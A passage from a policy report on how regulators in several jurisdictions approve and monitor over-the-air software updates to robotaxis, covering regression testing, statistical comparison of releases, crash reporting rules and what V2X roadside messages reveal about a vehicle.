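The US federal government requires no approval for any of these updates. NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from the federal safety standards, such as those with no steering wheel, because it can attach conditions to the exemption. In January 2026 the agency sought comments on the draft global regulation, including its possible conflicts with existing standards and its effect on innovation (*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, 2026). If the United States adopts the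 global text, it could add a safety case to self-certification without requiring approval before release.

### Four changes under each set of rules

Consider a robotaxi that may lawfully drive on city streets but not on freeways. Its maker plans four changes:

- a bug fix that stops the trip-recording software from crashing and has no effect on driving;
- a new survey of the same streets, in the same map format;
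- a perception network with the same design as before, retrained on new images;
- a setting that allows the car onto freeways, with no change to the code.

The table shows the probable outcome for each. The UN row assumes that No. 185 is in force, and the Chinese row assumes that MIIT has admitted the vehicle.

| Rules | Bug fix | New map | Retrained perception | First use of freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
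| UN Nos. 156 and 185 | Record and release | Maker assesses; probably a record | Maker assesses; extension if it may affect compliance | Extension or new approval |
| EU | Record and release | Record, unless approved particulars change | Authority decides if approved particulars change | Extension or new approval, plus any national permission |
| Great Britain | Depends on regulations under the Act | Depends on regulations under the Act | Must still pass the self-driving test; procedure depends on regulations | Authorisation must cover freeways |
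| China | Filing | Filing; approval if it updates the driving function | Approval | Approval |
| California | No new permit | No new permit for the same ODD | No new permit for the same ODD | Permit change |
| US federal | No approval | No approval | No approval | No approval |

Outside the federal system, regulators largely agree on how to treat a version that adds freeways, because the change is plain from the description of the ODD. They differ most on how to treat a retrained network. Retraining may matter more than the other changes, since it can alter how the car responds to every pedestrian in the city while barely changing the paperwork.

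A rule based on code alone would not cover the freeway setting, because every hash would match the approved version. But the car would travel at 65 miles an hour instead of 35 and need nearly three and a half times the distance to brake to a stop, since braking distance rises with the square of speed.

### Regression testing and the credibility of simulators

Manufacturers use regression testing, rerunning old scenarios on new software, to support the claim that nothing important has changed. The Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues lists it among the steps a manufacturer should consider when checking that an update suits the vehicles it targets. A robotaxi company might keep a library of 10,000 scenarios, some from real incidents and some invented, and run all of them in simulation before each release.

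An authority should ask for the list of scenarios whose results changed between releases, because a higher total score can conceal new failures. Suppose the old release passes 9,950 scenarios and the new one passes 9,960. The new release may have fixed 30 old failures and introduced 20 new ones, all involving cyclists at dusk. The authority should also ask for the margin in each scenario, because a pass-or-fail result would not show that a car that used to stop two metres short of a pedestrian now stops half a metre short.

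A perfect score also does not prove that behaviour outside the library is unchanged. If a manufacturer drew *n* scenarios at random from everything the car might meet, and the car passed them all, statisticians could put an upper limit on the true failure rate *p*. The chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 passes are still consistent with one failure in every 1,000 scenarios. A fixed library gives weaker assurance than this formula suggests, because it is not a random sample and engineers who have seen it for years will have tuned the software to it.

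The EU's tests for valet parking show the problem on a small scale. One test places an obstacle at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. A system could pass all of these and still miss an object halfway down the ramp. The European Commission describes the list as basic test cases and allows the authority to ask for more. Keeping some scenarios secret from the manufacturer would also help, because it could not tune its software to them. Public roads are far harder to cover with tests than a car park. A release can also make a car worse at something it used to do well, as a Waymo release did with stopped school buses.

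Simulated results also depend on the simulator. EU rules include criteria for assessing results from virtual tools, and the approach developed at the UN covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the ADS and ODD in question.

Accuracy is the easiest to check. The manufacturer drives a set of manoeuvres on a track, recreates them in the simulator and compares the results. Suppose another car cuts in 50 times, and the simulated gap between the cars is always within 30 centimetres of the measured one. The simulator is then accurate enough to support a claim that the car keeps two metres clear. A simulated gap of 20 centimetres could be a collision in reality, so it should count as a failure. The comparison also provides little evidence of accuracy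 in rain or around motorcycles if the track tests included neither.

The type of simulation has to match the software change. Many simulators give the planning software a ready-made list of objects and their positions. This makes them fast but bypasses perception, so even ten million simulated miles of this kind are no evidence about a retrained perception network. To test that network, the manufacturer can feed it recorded camera and radar data. But recordings do not respond to what the car does. If the new release brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded traffic still moves as it did before, and the cameras still show the scene from the old car's position. A fully artificial scene can respond to the car, although its images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network.

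If a manufacturer updates the simulator and the driving software in the same month, it should run the old release in the new simulator before attributing any difference in results to the new release.

### Small changes that add up

One objection to threshold rules is that a manufacturer might never cross the threshold and still end up with a system that nobody approved. Suppose an authority requires a new review when the rate of dangerous events rises by more than 5%, and the manufacturer compares each release with the one before. Twelve monthly releases that each raised the rate by 2% would all avoid review, but the rate would be about 27% higher by the end of the year (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27). This could happen without the manufacturer intending it, because a 2% change is hard to measure and each release may have improved something else.

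The usual response is to compare every release with the last approved version. In the example, the third release would be 6.1% worse than the approved one and would trigger a review. Regulation No. 156 already does something similar for functions, because its baseline is what the vehicle could do when the authority approved it. Under its wording, adding a function in five small steps does not exempt a manufacturer from the rule.

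This answers the objection for a single number, but driving has many aspects. A new version may handle pedestrians better and fire engines worse while the overall rate stays the same. The comparison therefore has to cover each kind of behaviour separately, and it can only cover the kinds that someone has thought to measure.

The baseline can also move. Suppose the authority examines evidence about freeways and grants an extension for freeway driving in June. If the June release becomes the new baseline for everything, six months of gradual change in how the car treats cyclists will have gone unreviewed. An authority can avoid this by moving the baseline only for the behaviour it examined and keeping the original for the rest. The manufacturer would then have to keep the originally approved release working so that it can run in the current simulator against new scenarios. That takes work,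 and becomes awkward once the sensors have changed, but it seems worthwhile to avoid a full review of every release.

### How aviation approves changes

Aviation regulators have dealt with modified designs for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design and classifies later changes as minor or major. A change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Even minor changes need approval, but the FAA can agree in advance on a method for approving them before the company submits its data. For a major change, the certificate holder can apply for an amended certificate. Any other company needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and its effect on the original aircraft.

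Supplemental certificates would suit robotaxis in one respect, because the company that writes the driving software often does not build the car. In October 2026, the UK and its certification agency raised the similar idea of approving an ADS as a separate technical unit. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this could avoid repeated assessments for different vehicle types. It could also leave legal responsibility unclear, and the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker.

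When the FAA decides whether a change to an aircraft is significant enough to require newer safety standards, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. The process can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s. During development, Boeing increased how far an automatic system called MCAS could move the aircraft's stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this but key certification engineers did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

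The FAA had a rule on cumulative change, so a better threshold would not have been enough. The people judging the safety assessment needed to know that Boeing had changed the design since writing it. An ADS authority faces the same danger with a product that changes much faster. It cannot simply copy the aviation process, because a company that releases software every two weeks would have several versions awaiting review at once.

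### The cost of delaying a fix

Delaying an update that repairs something dangerous is itself a safety risk. The steps in the UN guidance on No. 156 include no faster process for urgent repairs. Awkwardly, under the guidance, a fix that changes how an approved system behaves is also more likely to need prior approval than a cosmetic one.

Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, or 600,000 miles together, and a software fault causes one injury every six million miles. That is one injury every ten days, so reviewing a fix for 30 days before releasing it would allow three more injuries. Now suppose the fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault, which would cause one injury per million miles and take 14 days to find and remove. The new fault would cause 8.4 injuries, so at a 5% chance, releasing the fix at once would cause an expected 0.42 injuries. On these rough figures, immediate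 release is much safer, even if the review would certainly have caught the new fault. The two options would be equally safe if the chance of a new fault were about 36%.

The answer changes if the company can reduce the danger while it waits. If keeping its cars off the affected roads prevents 90% of the injuries, the 30-day review leads to 0.3 injuries, compared with 0.42 from releasing at once. Waymo's restrictions on the day of the April flood were a measure of this kind, although passengers lose some service while such limits last.

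An authority could therefore let a manufacturer narrow its cars' operating limits immediately and report the change afterwards, but still require approval to widen them. If no restriction would help, the authority could allow an urgent fix onto the road and then review it within days, provided the manufacturer could return every car to the previous release.

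## Comparing versions once they are in service

A software release can pass every review and still drive worse than the one it replaced. Regulators look for this through in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data from vehicles already on the road. To compare two releases, a regulator needs to know what went wrong under each and how much driving each one did. US rules provide a good deal of information about what went wrong but very little about the amount of driving.

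### What companies report to NHTSA

The main federal source is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current text, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires about 100 companies that NHTSA has named to report certain crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Similar rules cover Level 2 driver assistance.

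A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems are due by the 15th of the following month. These include any crash likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage, and less damaging crashes if the autonomous vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives over-the-air updates as one reason for collecting these reports monthly rather than quarterly.

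The shortest deadline used to be one day. NHTSA dropped it because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tend to call NHTSA about notable crashes before filing a report. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency that day and filed its report on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation on the day of the filing.

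The report form has a field for the "automation feature version". Companies may ask NHTSA to keep only three fields confidential: this one, the narrative, and the answer on whether the vehicle was within its ODD. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with a redaction notice in place of the version if the company has claimed confidentiality for it. An outsider can then learn that a company's car hit a cyclist, but not which software version the car was running.

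Even an unredacted entry may be too vague to use. The order describes the field as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator", so a company can fill it in without identifying a release. When NHTSA opened its investigations of the Santa Monica crash and of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, its opening documents identified the software only as Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, a label that has covered several years of releases. A company must also update a five-day report when it has new information for certain fields listed in the order. The version is not one of them, although a company that finds an error is supposed to tell NHTSA.

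The order does not require mileage reporting. NHTSA refused to add it in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage during an investigation. This is sensible when an analyst spends 15 minutes on a typical report and only has to decide whether to look further. But as a result, nobody at the federal level routinely receives the figures needed to compare one release with the next.

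The order also doesn't require reports of near misses or of traffic violations that cause no crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

### What California adds

Under California rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must send the DMV the full federal report on every reportable crash in the state, by the federal deadlines. Under the 2018 rules this duty covered only test fleets, although companies with deployed fleets reported crashes anyway, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since the new rule requires the full report, the DMV should receive the version field even where it is redacted from the public copy. Companies would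 still have to report to the DMV if NHTSA withdrew its order.

The other deadlines appear in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies with deployed driverless fleets report each quarter on immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving looked dangerous. The officer records the alleged violation, time, place and number plate, but cannot know the software version.

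California's rules let the DMV request information when it follows up an incident, including the software version number, video and a description of any remedy. The company must answer within a reasonable time, or sooner if the DMV suspects an imminent hazard.

California also requires companies with deployed fleets to report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode. (For privately owned cars, a total is enough.) The figures are not split by software version. If a robotaxi drove 15,000 miles in a quarter and received a new release every two weeks, the DMV would need installation dates and daily mileage to work out how many miles it drove on each release. With those records for every vehicle, it could total the miles driven on each release in the state. The reporting sections of the rules do not require the DMV to publish any of this.

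### In-service monitoring under Regulation No. 185

Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, manufacturers will have to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds that define a critical occurrence. Shared thresholds would help because two manufacturers might otherwise define critical occurrences differently, and the one that counted more events as critical would look more dangerous.

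GlobalAutoRegs' summary mentions no requirement to report mileage for each software release or to publish the reports, so an authority that wants either may have to ask for it. There is still time to change the templates. The drafting group listed in-service monitoring among the provisions that need improvement and left its practical implementation for later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission submitted candidate amendments on in-service monitoring in October 2026 for the second phase of drafting.

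### Why crash counts mislead

NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles had Waymo's fifth-generation ADS in October 2025, and 3,067 in January 2026. If each car drove as far as before and the software was exactly as safe, the number of crashes would still have risen by about half. The usual correction is to divide by distance:

rate per million miles = (events ÷ miles driven) × 1,000,000

A staged rollout makes this correction essential. Suppose a company drives two million miles in a week and has installed a new release on a tenth of its cars. The old release has nine crashes in 1.8 million miles, and the new one has two in 200,000 miles. By count the new release looks much safer, but its rate is ten per million miles against five for the old one. (Two crashes are far too few to prove anything, but they are a reason to slow the rollout.)

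A rate can also be misleading if the newer release drives on harder roads. This often happens because companies expand into new areas as their software improves. In this invented example, the new release is safer than the old one in both places but looks worse overall.

| | Quiet suburbs | Dense city centre | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 8 crashes in 8 million miles (1.0 per million) | 8 crashes in 2 million miles (4.0 per million) | 16 crashes in 10 million miles (1.6 per million) |
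| New release | 1 crash in 2 million miles (0.5 per million) | 24 crashes in 8 million miles (3.0 per million) | 25 crashes in 10 million miles (2.5 per million) |

A regulator that had only the last column might order the company to go back to the more dangerous release. To avoid this, the regulator needs mileage by road type as well as by version.

Changes in the reporting rules can create false trends too. Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash. They can now leave out minor crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, so a July 2025 release would look better than a May release even if the two drove identically. NHTSA also warns that in earlier reports companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

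A staged rollout makes it easier to compare two releases because, for a few weeks, both drive in the same city, in the same weather and traffic. If the company picks the first cars at random and sends both groups on the same kinds of trip, any difference in their rates is due to either chance or the software. Comparing one month with the next is less reliable because conditions change. The company can compare every release this way, but a regulator can do so only if it knows which cars had which release and how far they drove.

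### Encounters as a better denominator

Miles are a poor measure of exposure to situations that a car seldom meets. Suppose a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets 1,000 stopped school buses in a term-time week and 20 in a week in July. If it passes none of them illegally, its rate of illegal passes per million miles is zero in both weeks. But the term-time week is much stronger evidence. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to simulated scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of buses the car passes illegally is about 0.3% for that week. For the July week, the limit is about 14%.

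The better measure here is failures per encounter, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus or wrong manoeuvres per closed lane. This requires an agreed definition of an encounter, such as the car coming within 50 metres of a bus with its stop arm out, and a count that does not depend entirely on the car. If the software fails to recognise a bus and drives past, the car's log may contain neither the encounter nor the failure, so the release with the worst perception could have the lowest recorded failure rate. For closed lanes, the road authority's list of roadworks could provide a check, because a car whose track passes a listed closure had an encounter even if its software did not detect the closure. Roadside equipment might also supply some of these counts.

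Failures per mile are still worth reporting alongside failures per hazard encountered. Waymo's restrictions after the April 2026 flood, for example, would have lowered the failure rate per mile but not the rate per flooded road. With both figures, a regulator could tell whether a car handles floods better or just avoids them.

### Two illustrations

Both calculations use invented event counts. The mileage in the first comes from NHTSA, which put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025.

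Suppose one release does all of that driving for six weeks, or 12 million miles, without a serious crash. If such crashes happen independently, the 3/*n* rule also works for distance, with *n* in millions of miles. The 95% upper bound is therefore 3/12, or about 0.25 serious crashes per million miles, which is one every four million miles.

This may be good enough for crashes that put someone in hospital, depending on the standard, but it is useless for deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about 0.01 per million. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.01 would take 300 million miles without a death, or 150 weeks of driving at the same pace on one unchanged release.

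Suppose one release has 12 crashes and the next has four, over equal mileage. If the two were equally safe, each of the 16 crashes would have been equally likely to happen under either release, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 in 65,536, or about 0.04. This is the one-sided p-value, which suits an analyst who decided in advance to test only whether the new release was safer. Testing for a difference in either direction requires the two-sided value, which is twice as large, at about 0.08.

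The same data show a significant improvement at the 5% level on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided test. A regulator should choose the test before it sees the figures. It will usually need the two-sided test, because it cares at least as much about a worse release as about a better one. The uncertainty is also very large. A 95% confidence interval for the old release's rate runs from slightly below the new release's rate to about 13 times as high.

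The result would be even weaker if the company had replaced the old release because of those 12 crashes. When a company replaces a release after an unusually high number of crashes, that number was probably partly due to chance, so the next release will tend to look better even if the software hasn't improved.

Both calculations assume that events are independent, but robotaxi failures often are not, because every car in a fleet can make the same mistake at once. During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Counted separately, those stops would make the release running that day look far worse than any other, with a tiny p-value. When comparing versions, it is safer to treat the blackout as one event that affected many cars. Waymo has since updated the software to cope better with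 dark traffic signals, but until there is another blackout, an absence of mass stops would show little about whether the update works.

### When releases last only a few weeks

A release that a company replaces after two weeks can collect at most four million miles at Waymo's October 2025 pace, and less if the rollout is gradual. If it had no events in those four million miles, the upper bound on its event rate would be 0.75 per million miles. Comparing it with its predecessor takes more miles. Suppose the old release has one serious crash per million miles. A regulator would need about 23 million miles on each release to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has doubled the rate, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 430 million miles on each, or more than four years per release at the same pace.

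Larger fleets will help, but frequent testing produces false alarms. A company that issues 25 releases a year, each tested against the last at the 5% level, has roughly a 70% chance of at least one false alarm even if every release is equally safe. Testing ten kinds of event for each release would produce about a dozen false alarms a year.

One response is to pool releases, for example by comparing everything that ran in the spring with everything that ran in the autumn. This is a reasonable way to look for a slow decline over many updates whose individual effects are too small to detect. But it dilutes the effect of a single bad release that was on the road for a fortnight.

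Another option is to count something more common than crashes, such as hard braking. If an event happens ten times per million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week will record about 260 in a quarter, enough to have a good chance of detecting a 27% rise between quarters. California already requires test fleets to report each time a car slows by at least three metres per second while braking harder than five metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. Deployed fleets, which carry the public, are exempt. A rise in hard braking does not necessarily mean that a version is less safe, because a car may brake hard more often when it has become better at noticing pedestrians.

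One video of a robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus is enough to prove that the release can do this, and the company can replay the scene in simulation to see whether the next release does it too. Finding out how often it happens, and whether a fix has made it rarer across the fleet, requires rates. When a release is in service only briefly, the regulator will usually have to rely on pre-release evidence and investigations of individual events, and use the fleet's figures to catch large failures.

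### The dispute over confidentiality

Manufacturers have some good reasons to keep version data private. A dated list of releases, with crashes and mileage for each city, would show competitors how often a company updates its software and where it is having trouble. A precise version number might also help an attacker find cars with a known security hole.

Carmakers worry about unfair comparisons. Auto Innovators, their trade group, told NHTSA that the crash data are of limited use for meaningful analysis because they aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven. That is true of the current data, and the remedy is to publish those figures too. But the group also complains about the burden of reporting, which is an argument for reporting less.

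The case for disclosure starts with state motor vehicle agencies, which deal with these cars every day in crash investigations, roadside enforcement and emergency response, according to AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*. NHTSA says the law forbids it to give confidential information to third parties, including state governments. A state without a rule like California's may therefore have to investigate a crash using the redacted public copy. NHTSA lists Consumer Reports (2026), the Virginia and Texas transport departments and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety among the commenters on the order who raised concerns about publication or the reliability of the public reports.

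Researchers also want the data so that they can check companies' own safety studies. If only the company knows which release was driving in each crash, outsiders cannot check a study's conclusion that the latest release is safer.

NHTSA justifies publishing most of the form on the grounds that the same kind of information is widely available from the police. This reasoning does not apply to the software version, which a police officer cannot see on the car. The legal distinction is fair, but it leaves the public without the only field they cannot get elsewhere.

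Neutral release codes would meet most of the objections on both sides. The company would give each release an arbitrary code, such as "release 47", use it in every report, and tell only the regulator which internal version it refers to. The public could then group crashes by release without learning what the company had changed. Competitors might still learn how often the company updates its cars, but publishing the figures three months late would make that information less useful. Descriptions of what changed in each release are much more sensitive, and there is a strong case for sharing them only with the regulator.

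### A minimum useful report

A report that allowed fair comparison of versions would need four parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Each event | The car's configuration, with a code for the release; time, place and type of event; whether the car was within its ODD |
| Each release | Dates of installation and removal; number of cars each week; how the company chose the first cars |
| Exposure | Miles driven by each release, split by city and type of road |
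| Rare situations | Encounters and failures for each release, for a short agreed list such as stopped school buses and closed lanes |

A typical line might show that vehicles running release 47 drove 1.1 million miles on San Francisco streets between 1 and 14 March, encountered 310 stopped school buses and passed one illegally.

The first part needs little more than a stricter version field on the existing federal form, but the rest would be new. NHTSA objects to the burden, but it also notes that autonomous vehicles tend to have advanced recording and data links, and a company that manages a staged rollout must already know which cars have which release. Once a company has written the database query, a monthly table of mileage should take less work than the two hours NHTSA allows for a single crash report. Counting encounters would take more work, because companies would have to agree on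 definitions and search their logs, so the list should start with two or three situations.

All of this information would still come from the company. Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification, including tamper-proof digital records. NHTSA declined, saying this was outside the scope of an incident-reporting scheme and would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. It does compare companies' filings with police reports, media reports and complaints, which may reveal a missing crash but not a wrong version number or inflated mileage. Occasional audits of the underlying logs would cost less than verifying every report and would not delay reporting. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and if it publishes a proposal, the public can argue for a wider scope.

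## What vehicle-to-roadside messages reveal about a vehicle

Roadside radio could give a regulator a record of a robotaxi's driving that does not come from the company's files. A vehicle with a V2X radio typically broadcasts its position and motion ten times a second, and a road authority with a roadside unit in range can keep a copy. The record is only partly independent, because the vehicle still generates the messages. The record's value also depends on what the messages contain, and engineers designed them to prevent collisions and manage traffic.

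### Radio, messages and certificates

The bottom layer of a V2X system is the radio. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is a variant of Wi-Fi for moving vehicles, and its European version is called ITS-G5. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) uses mobile phone technology, but vehicles can send messages to each other and to roadside units without going through a base station. The older form of C-V2X uses LTE, the 4G standard. A newer form uses 5G and also lets the sender address a message to one vehicle or a group and request confirmation of receipt. A radio built for one of these three technologies cannot decode the other two, so a roadside unit with only an LTE-based radio would record nothing from a passing DSRC car. Spectrum rules largely determine which radio a country uses.

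IEEE 1609.3, a networking standard that operates above the radio layer, adds a short header to each message. SIP-adus' *IEEE and SAE V2X and CAV Standards* (2021), a presentation to a Japanese automated driving workshop, shows that safety messages are broadcast. The car needs no connection to the roadside unit and does not know who has received the message.

The message set defines what the transmitted bits mean. North American vehicles use SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), usually called J2735. Europe uses messages from the standards body ETSI. The message set is largely separate from the radio. Iteris' *SAE J2735 DSRC Message Set*, part of the US reference architecture for connected vehicles, lists uses of J2735 over both DSRC and LTE-based links.

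The IEEE 1609.2 security standard lets a receiver check that a message comes from an authorised device. Each device holds certificates, which are digital credentials from a trusted authority that contain a public key and state what the holder may send. For example, a comment in ETSI's *DSRC.asn*, a file of message definitions, describes a certificate that identifies the sender of a traffic signal request as police. Ordinary vehicles use pseudonym certificates, which show that a message is genuine without revealing which vehicle sent it.

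### Inside a Basic Safety Message

The main vehicle message in J2735 is the Basic Safety Message. Its compulsory core always has the same fields. The example below describes an invented robotaxi braking for a junction.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message count | A counter from 0 to 127, so that a receiver can notice gaps | 57 |
| Temporary ID | A random four-byte number | A3 1F 09 C2 |
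| Time | Milliseconds since the current minute began | 21,400 |
| Latitude, longitude, elevation | The vehicle's estimated position | A point 100 metres west of the junction |
| Positional accuracy | The likely error, as an ellipse around that point | 1.5 by 1 metres |
| Transmission | Neutral, park, forward or reverse | Forward |
| Speed | Steps of 0.02 metres per second | 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) |
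| Heading | Degrees clockwise from north | 90° |
| Steering wheel angle | Steps of 1.5° | 0° |
| Acceleration | Three directions, plus the rate of turning | −2.5 metres per second squared, forwards |
| Brakes | Brakes applied at each wheel; state of anti-lock and stability systems | All four applied |
| Size | Width and length | 2.0 by 4.7 metres |

The core takes up only 290 bits, or about 37 bytes, before the signature and headers. Adding a standard 256-bit hash of the driving software would nearly double its size.

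The messages are also designed for ordinary cars. SAE International defines the steering field as the angle of "the driver's steering wheel", so a robotaxi built without one would presumably send the code for "unavailable".

Optional extensions can follow the core. The safety extension has flags for events such as hard braking, and it gives the car's recent path, predicted path and exterior light status. Another covers special vehicles, such as a police car with its lights flashing. A third, supplementary extension covers vehicle class, trailers and breakdowns, and now has an entry for school buses. If a district's buses broadcast that entry, a roadside unit near a bus stop could log when a bus and a robotaxi were there together, which would give the regulator an independent count of encounters.

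### From the vehicle to the roadside unit

Suppose the junction in the example has a roadside unit on the signal pole. The robotaxi's V2X unit takes the car's position from a satellite receiver, and its speed, steering and brake data from the car's internal network. It packs these into a message, signs it with the private key that matches its current certificate, attaches the certificate or a short digest of it, and broadcasts the message. The ADS need not be involved, and the message would be the same if a human were driving in the same way.

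The roadside unit checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, has not expired or been revoked, and permits this kind of message. After decoding the message, it can calculate that a car slowing at this rate will stop in about 36 metres, well before the junction. Other vehicles make similar calculations to warn their drivers of a collision. The message is well suited to that purpose because a driver about to hit another car needs to know its position and speed, regardless of its manufacturer or software.

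The roadside unit may then discard the message or forward it to a server. Open Data Network's *Advanced Messaging Concept Development Basic Safety Message* describes a set of message records from a US test, with time stamps from November 2016. Each record shows when the message was sent and received, and either which roadside unit forwarded it or that it came over a cellular link. At 30 mph, a car takes about 45 seconds to cross 600 metres of coverage and sends about 450 messages in that time, enough to trace its path in detail.

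A trace like this could show that a car crossed the stop line after the signal turned red, since the road authority also knows the signal's timing. But at 13.4 metres per second, a position error of 1.5 metres shifts the measured crossing time by about a tenth of a second. If a car appears to have crossed half a second after the signal turned red, it probably did cross on red, but position error alone could explain an apparent delay of a tenth of a second.

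### Messages about hazards, surroundings and plans

The European counterpart of the Basic Safety Message is the Cooperative Awareness Message. It contains similar information, but the car sends it between one and ten times a second, more often when its speed, position or heading is changing quickly. Another message, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message, reports hazards such as a broken-down vehicle or a slippery road. C-Roads' *C-ITS Message Profiles and Parameters*, a specification that European road operators use to make their systems compatible, includes both messages, along with some that go from the road to the vehicle, such as descriptions of lanes.

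Newer messages describe more than the sender's own movements. ETSI's Collective Perception Message and SAE's Sensor Data Sharing Message list objects that a vehicle or roadside unit has detected, with their estimated positions and speeds. A car behind a lorry can then receive the position of a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors.

Manoeuvre-sharing messages let vehicles announce or negotiate what they will do next. For example, a car joining a motorway might request a gap from another car. These messages are part of cooperative driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) defines the field's terms and distinguishes between sharing status, sharing intentions, seeking agreement and following instructions.

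SAE International's 2022 edition of the J2735 dictionary adds messages for sensor sharing, manoeuvre sharing, tolls, road weather and signal priority. It only reserves a place for some of these messages, and other SAE standards define their contents.

### Testing the messages against a regulator's questions

A regulator investigating a robotaxi would want answers to the questions in this table.

| Question | Basic Safety Message | Other V2X messages |
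|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle is this? | Only a temporary ID, a pseudonym certificate and the car's size | Probe data can include the vehicle identification number, mainly for fleets |
| Which software version? | No field | No J2735 data element for it |
| Is the ADS driving? | No field | Older European messages can flag cruise control, which is not an ADS |
| What did it perceive? | Nothing about its surroundings | Some detected objects, if the car shares them |
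| What did it intend? | Indicator lights and a simple predicted path, both optional | A planned manoeuvre, if the car shares it |
| Can the record serve as evidence? | Yes for origin and integrity; its contents may still be wrong | The same, if the message is signed |

The best source for a vehicle's identity is an optional part of J2735 for fleet vehicles, which can hold the vehicle identification number and a code for the owner. Vehicles can include it when they send a roadside unit probe data, which are snapshots of their recent driving. SAE International describes it as suitable for fleets that can, or must, safely release such information, and a robotaxi fleet fits that description well. But SAE has stopped developing the original probe messages and directs builders to a newer standard, J2945/C.

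The 2024 edition of J2735 defines 176 data frames and 257 data elements, but none is named for software version or for whether an ADS is driving. The entries cover details as specific as the type of snow on the road and the height of a car's bumpers, but the closest ones to software version identify revisions of satellite-positioning formats. SAE defines the sensor-sharing and manoeuvre messages separately, in J3224 and J3186, so this list does not show what they contain.

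Europe's first-release awareness standard, EN 302 637-2, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2015) also published, has no field for ADS status or software version. Its optional flags for cruise control and adaptive cruise control report only driver assistance. Release 2 allows more optional content, and ETSI published its latest edition, *Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), in May. A regulator should check that edition before concluding that the messages cannot report automation status.

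US planners have considered how a vehicle could report whether a person or an automated system is driving. Florida Department of Transportation's *automated vehicle control status* describes a data flow in which a connected vehicle reports its "current mode and operational status" so that it can check in and out of lanes reserved for automated driving. The data flow belongs to a planning architecture, which sets out what information should pass between systems, and it does not create a field in the Basic Safety Message.

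The newer messages are ambiguous evidence of what an ADS detected. If a pedestrian is missing from a car's sensor-sharing message, the perception software may have failed to detect her, or the V2X unit may have left her out to save radio capacity. If she is in the message, the planning software may still have ignored her. A message that shares a manoeuvre is better evidence of what the ADS planned to do, but a robotaxi that never coordinates with other vehicles will not send one. The car's internal log is a much better source for both what the ADS detected and what it planned.

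As with software updates, a valid signature shows a message's origin and integrity, but not that its contents are correct. The Open Data Network entry, for example, gives vehicle widths in centimetres, but its sample values run from 72 to 83. No car is that narrow, although the figures would be reasonable in inches. A message containing these values could still have a valid signature.

For the record to be useful in an investigation, the server needs to keep the original signed messages and their certificates, because nobody can check a signature from the decoded values alone. The time field restarts every minute, so the full date and time have to come from the security header or the receiver's clock. The message counter returns to zero after 128 messages, or 12.8 seconds at the usual rate, so it cannot reliably show how many messages are missing in a longer gap.

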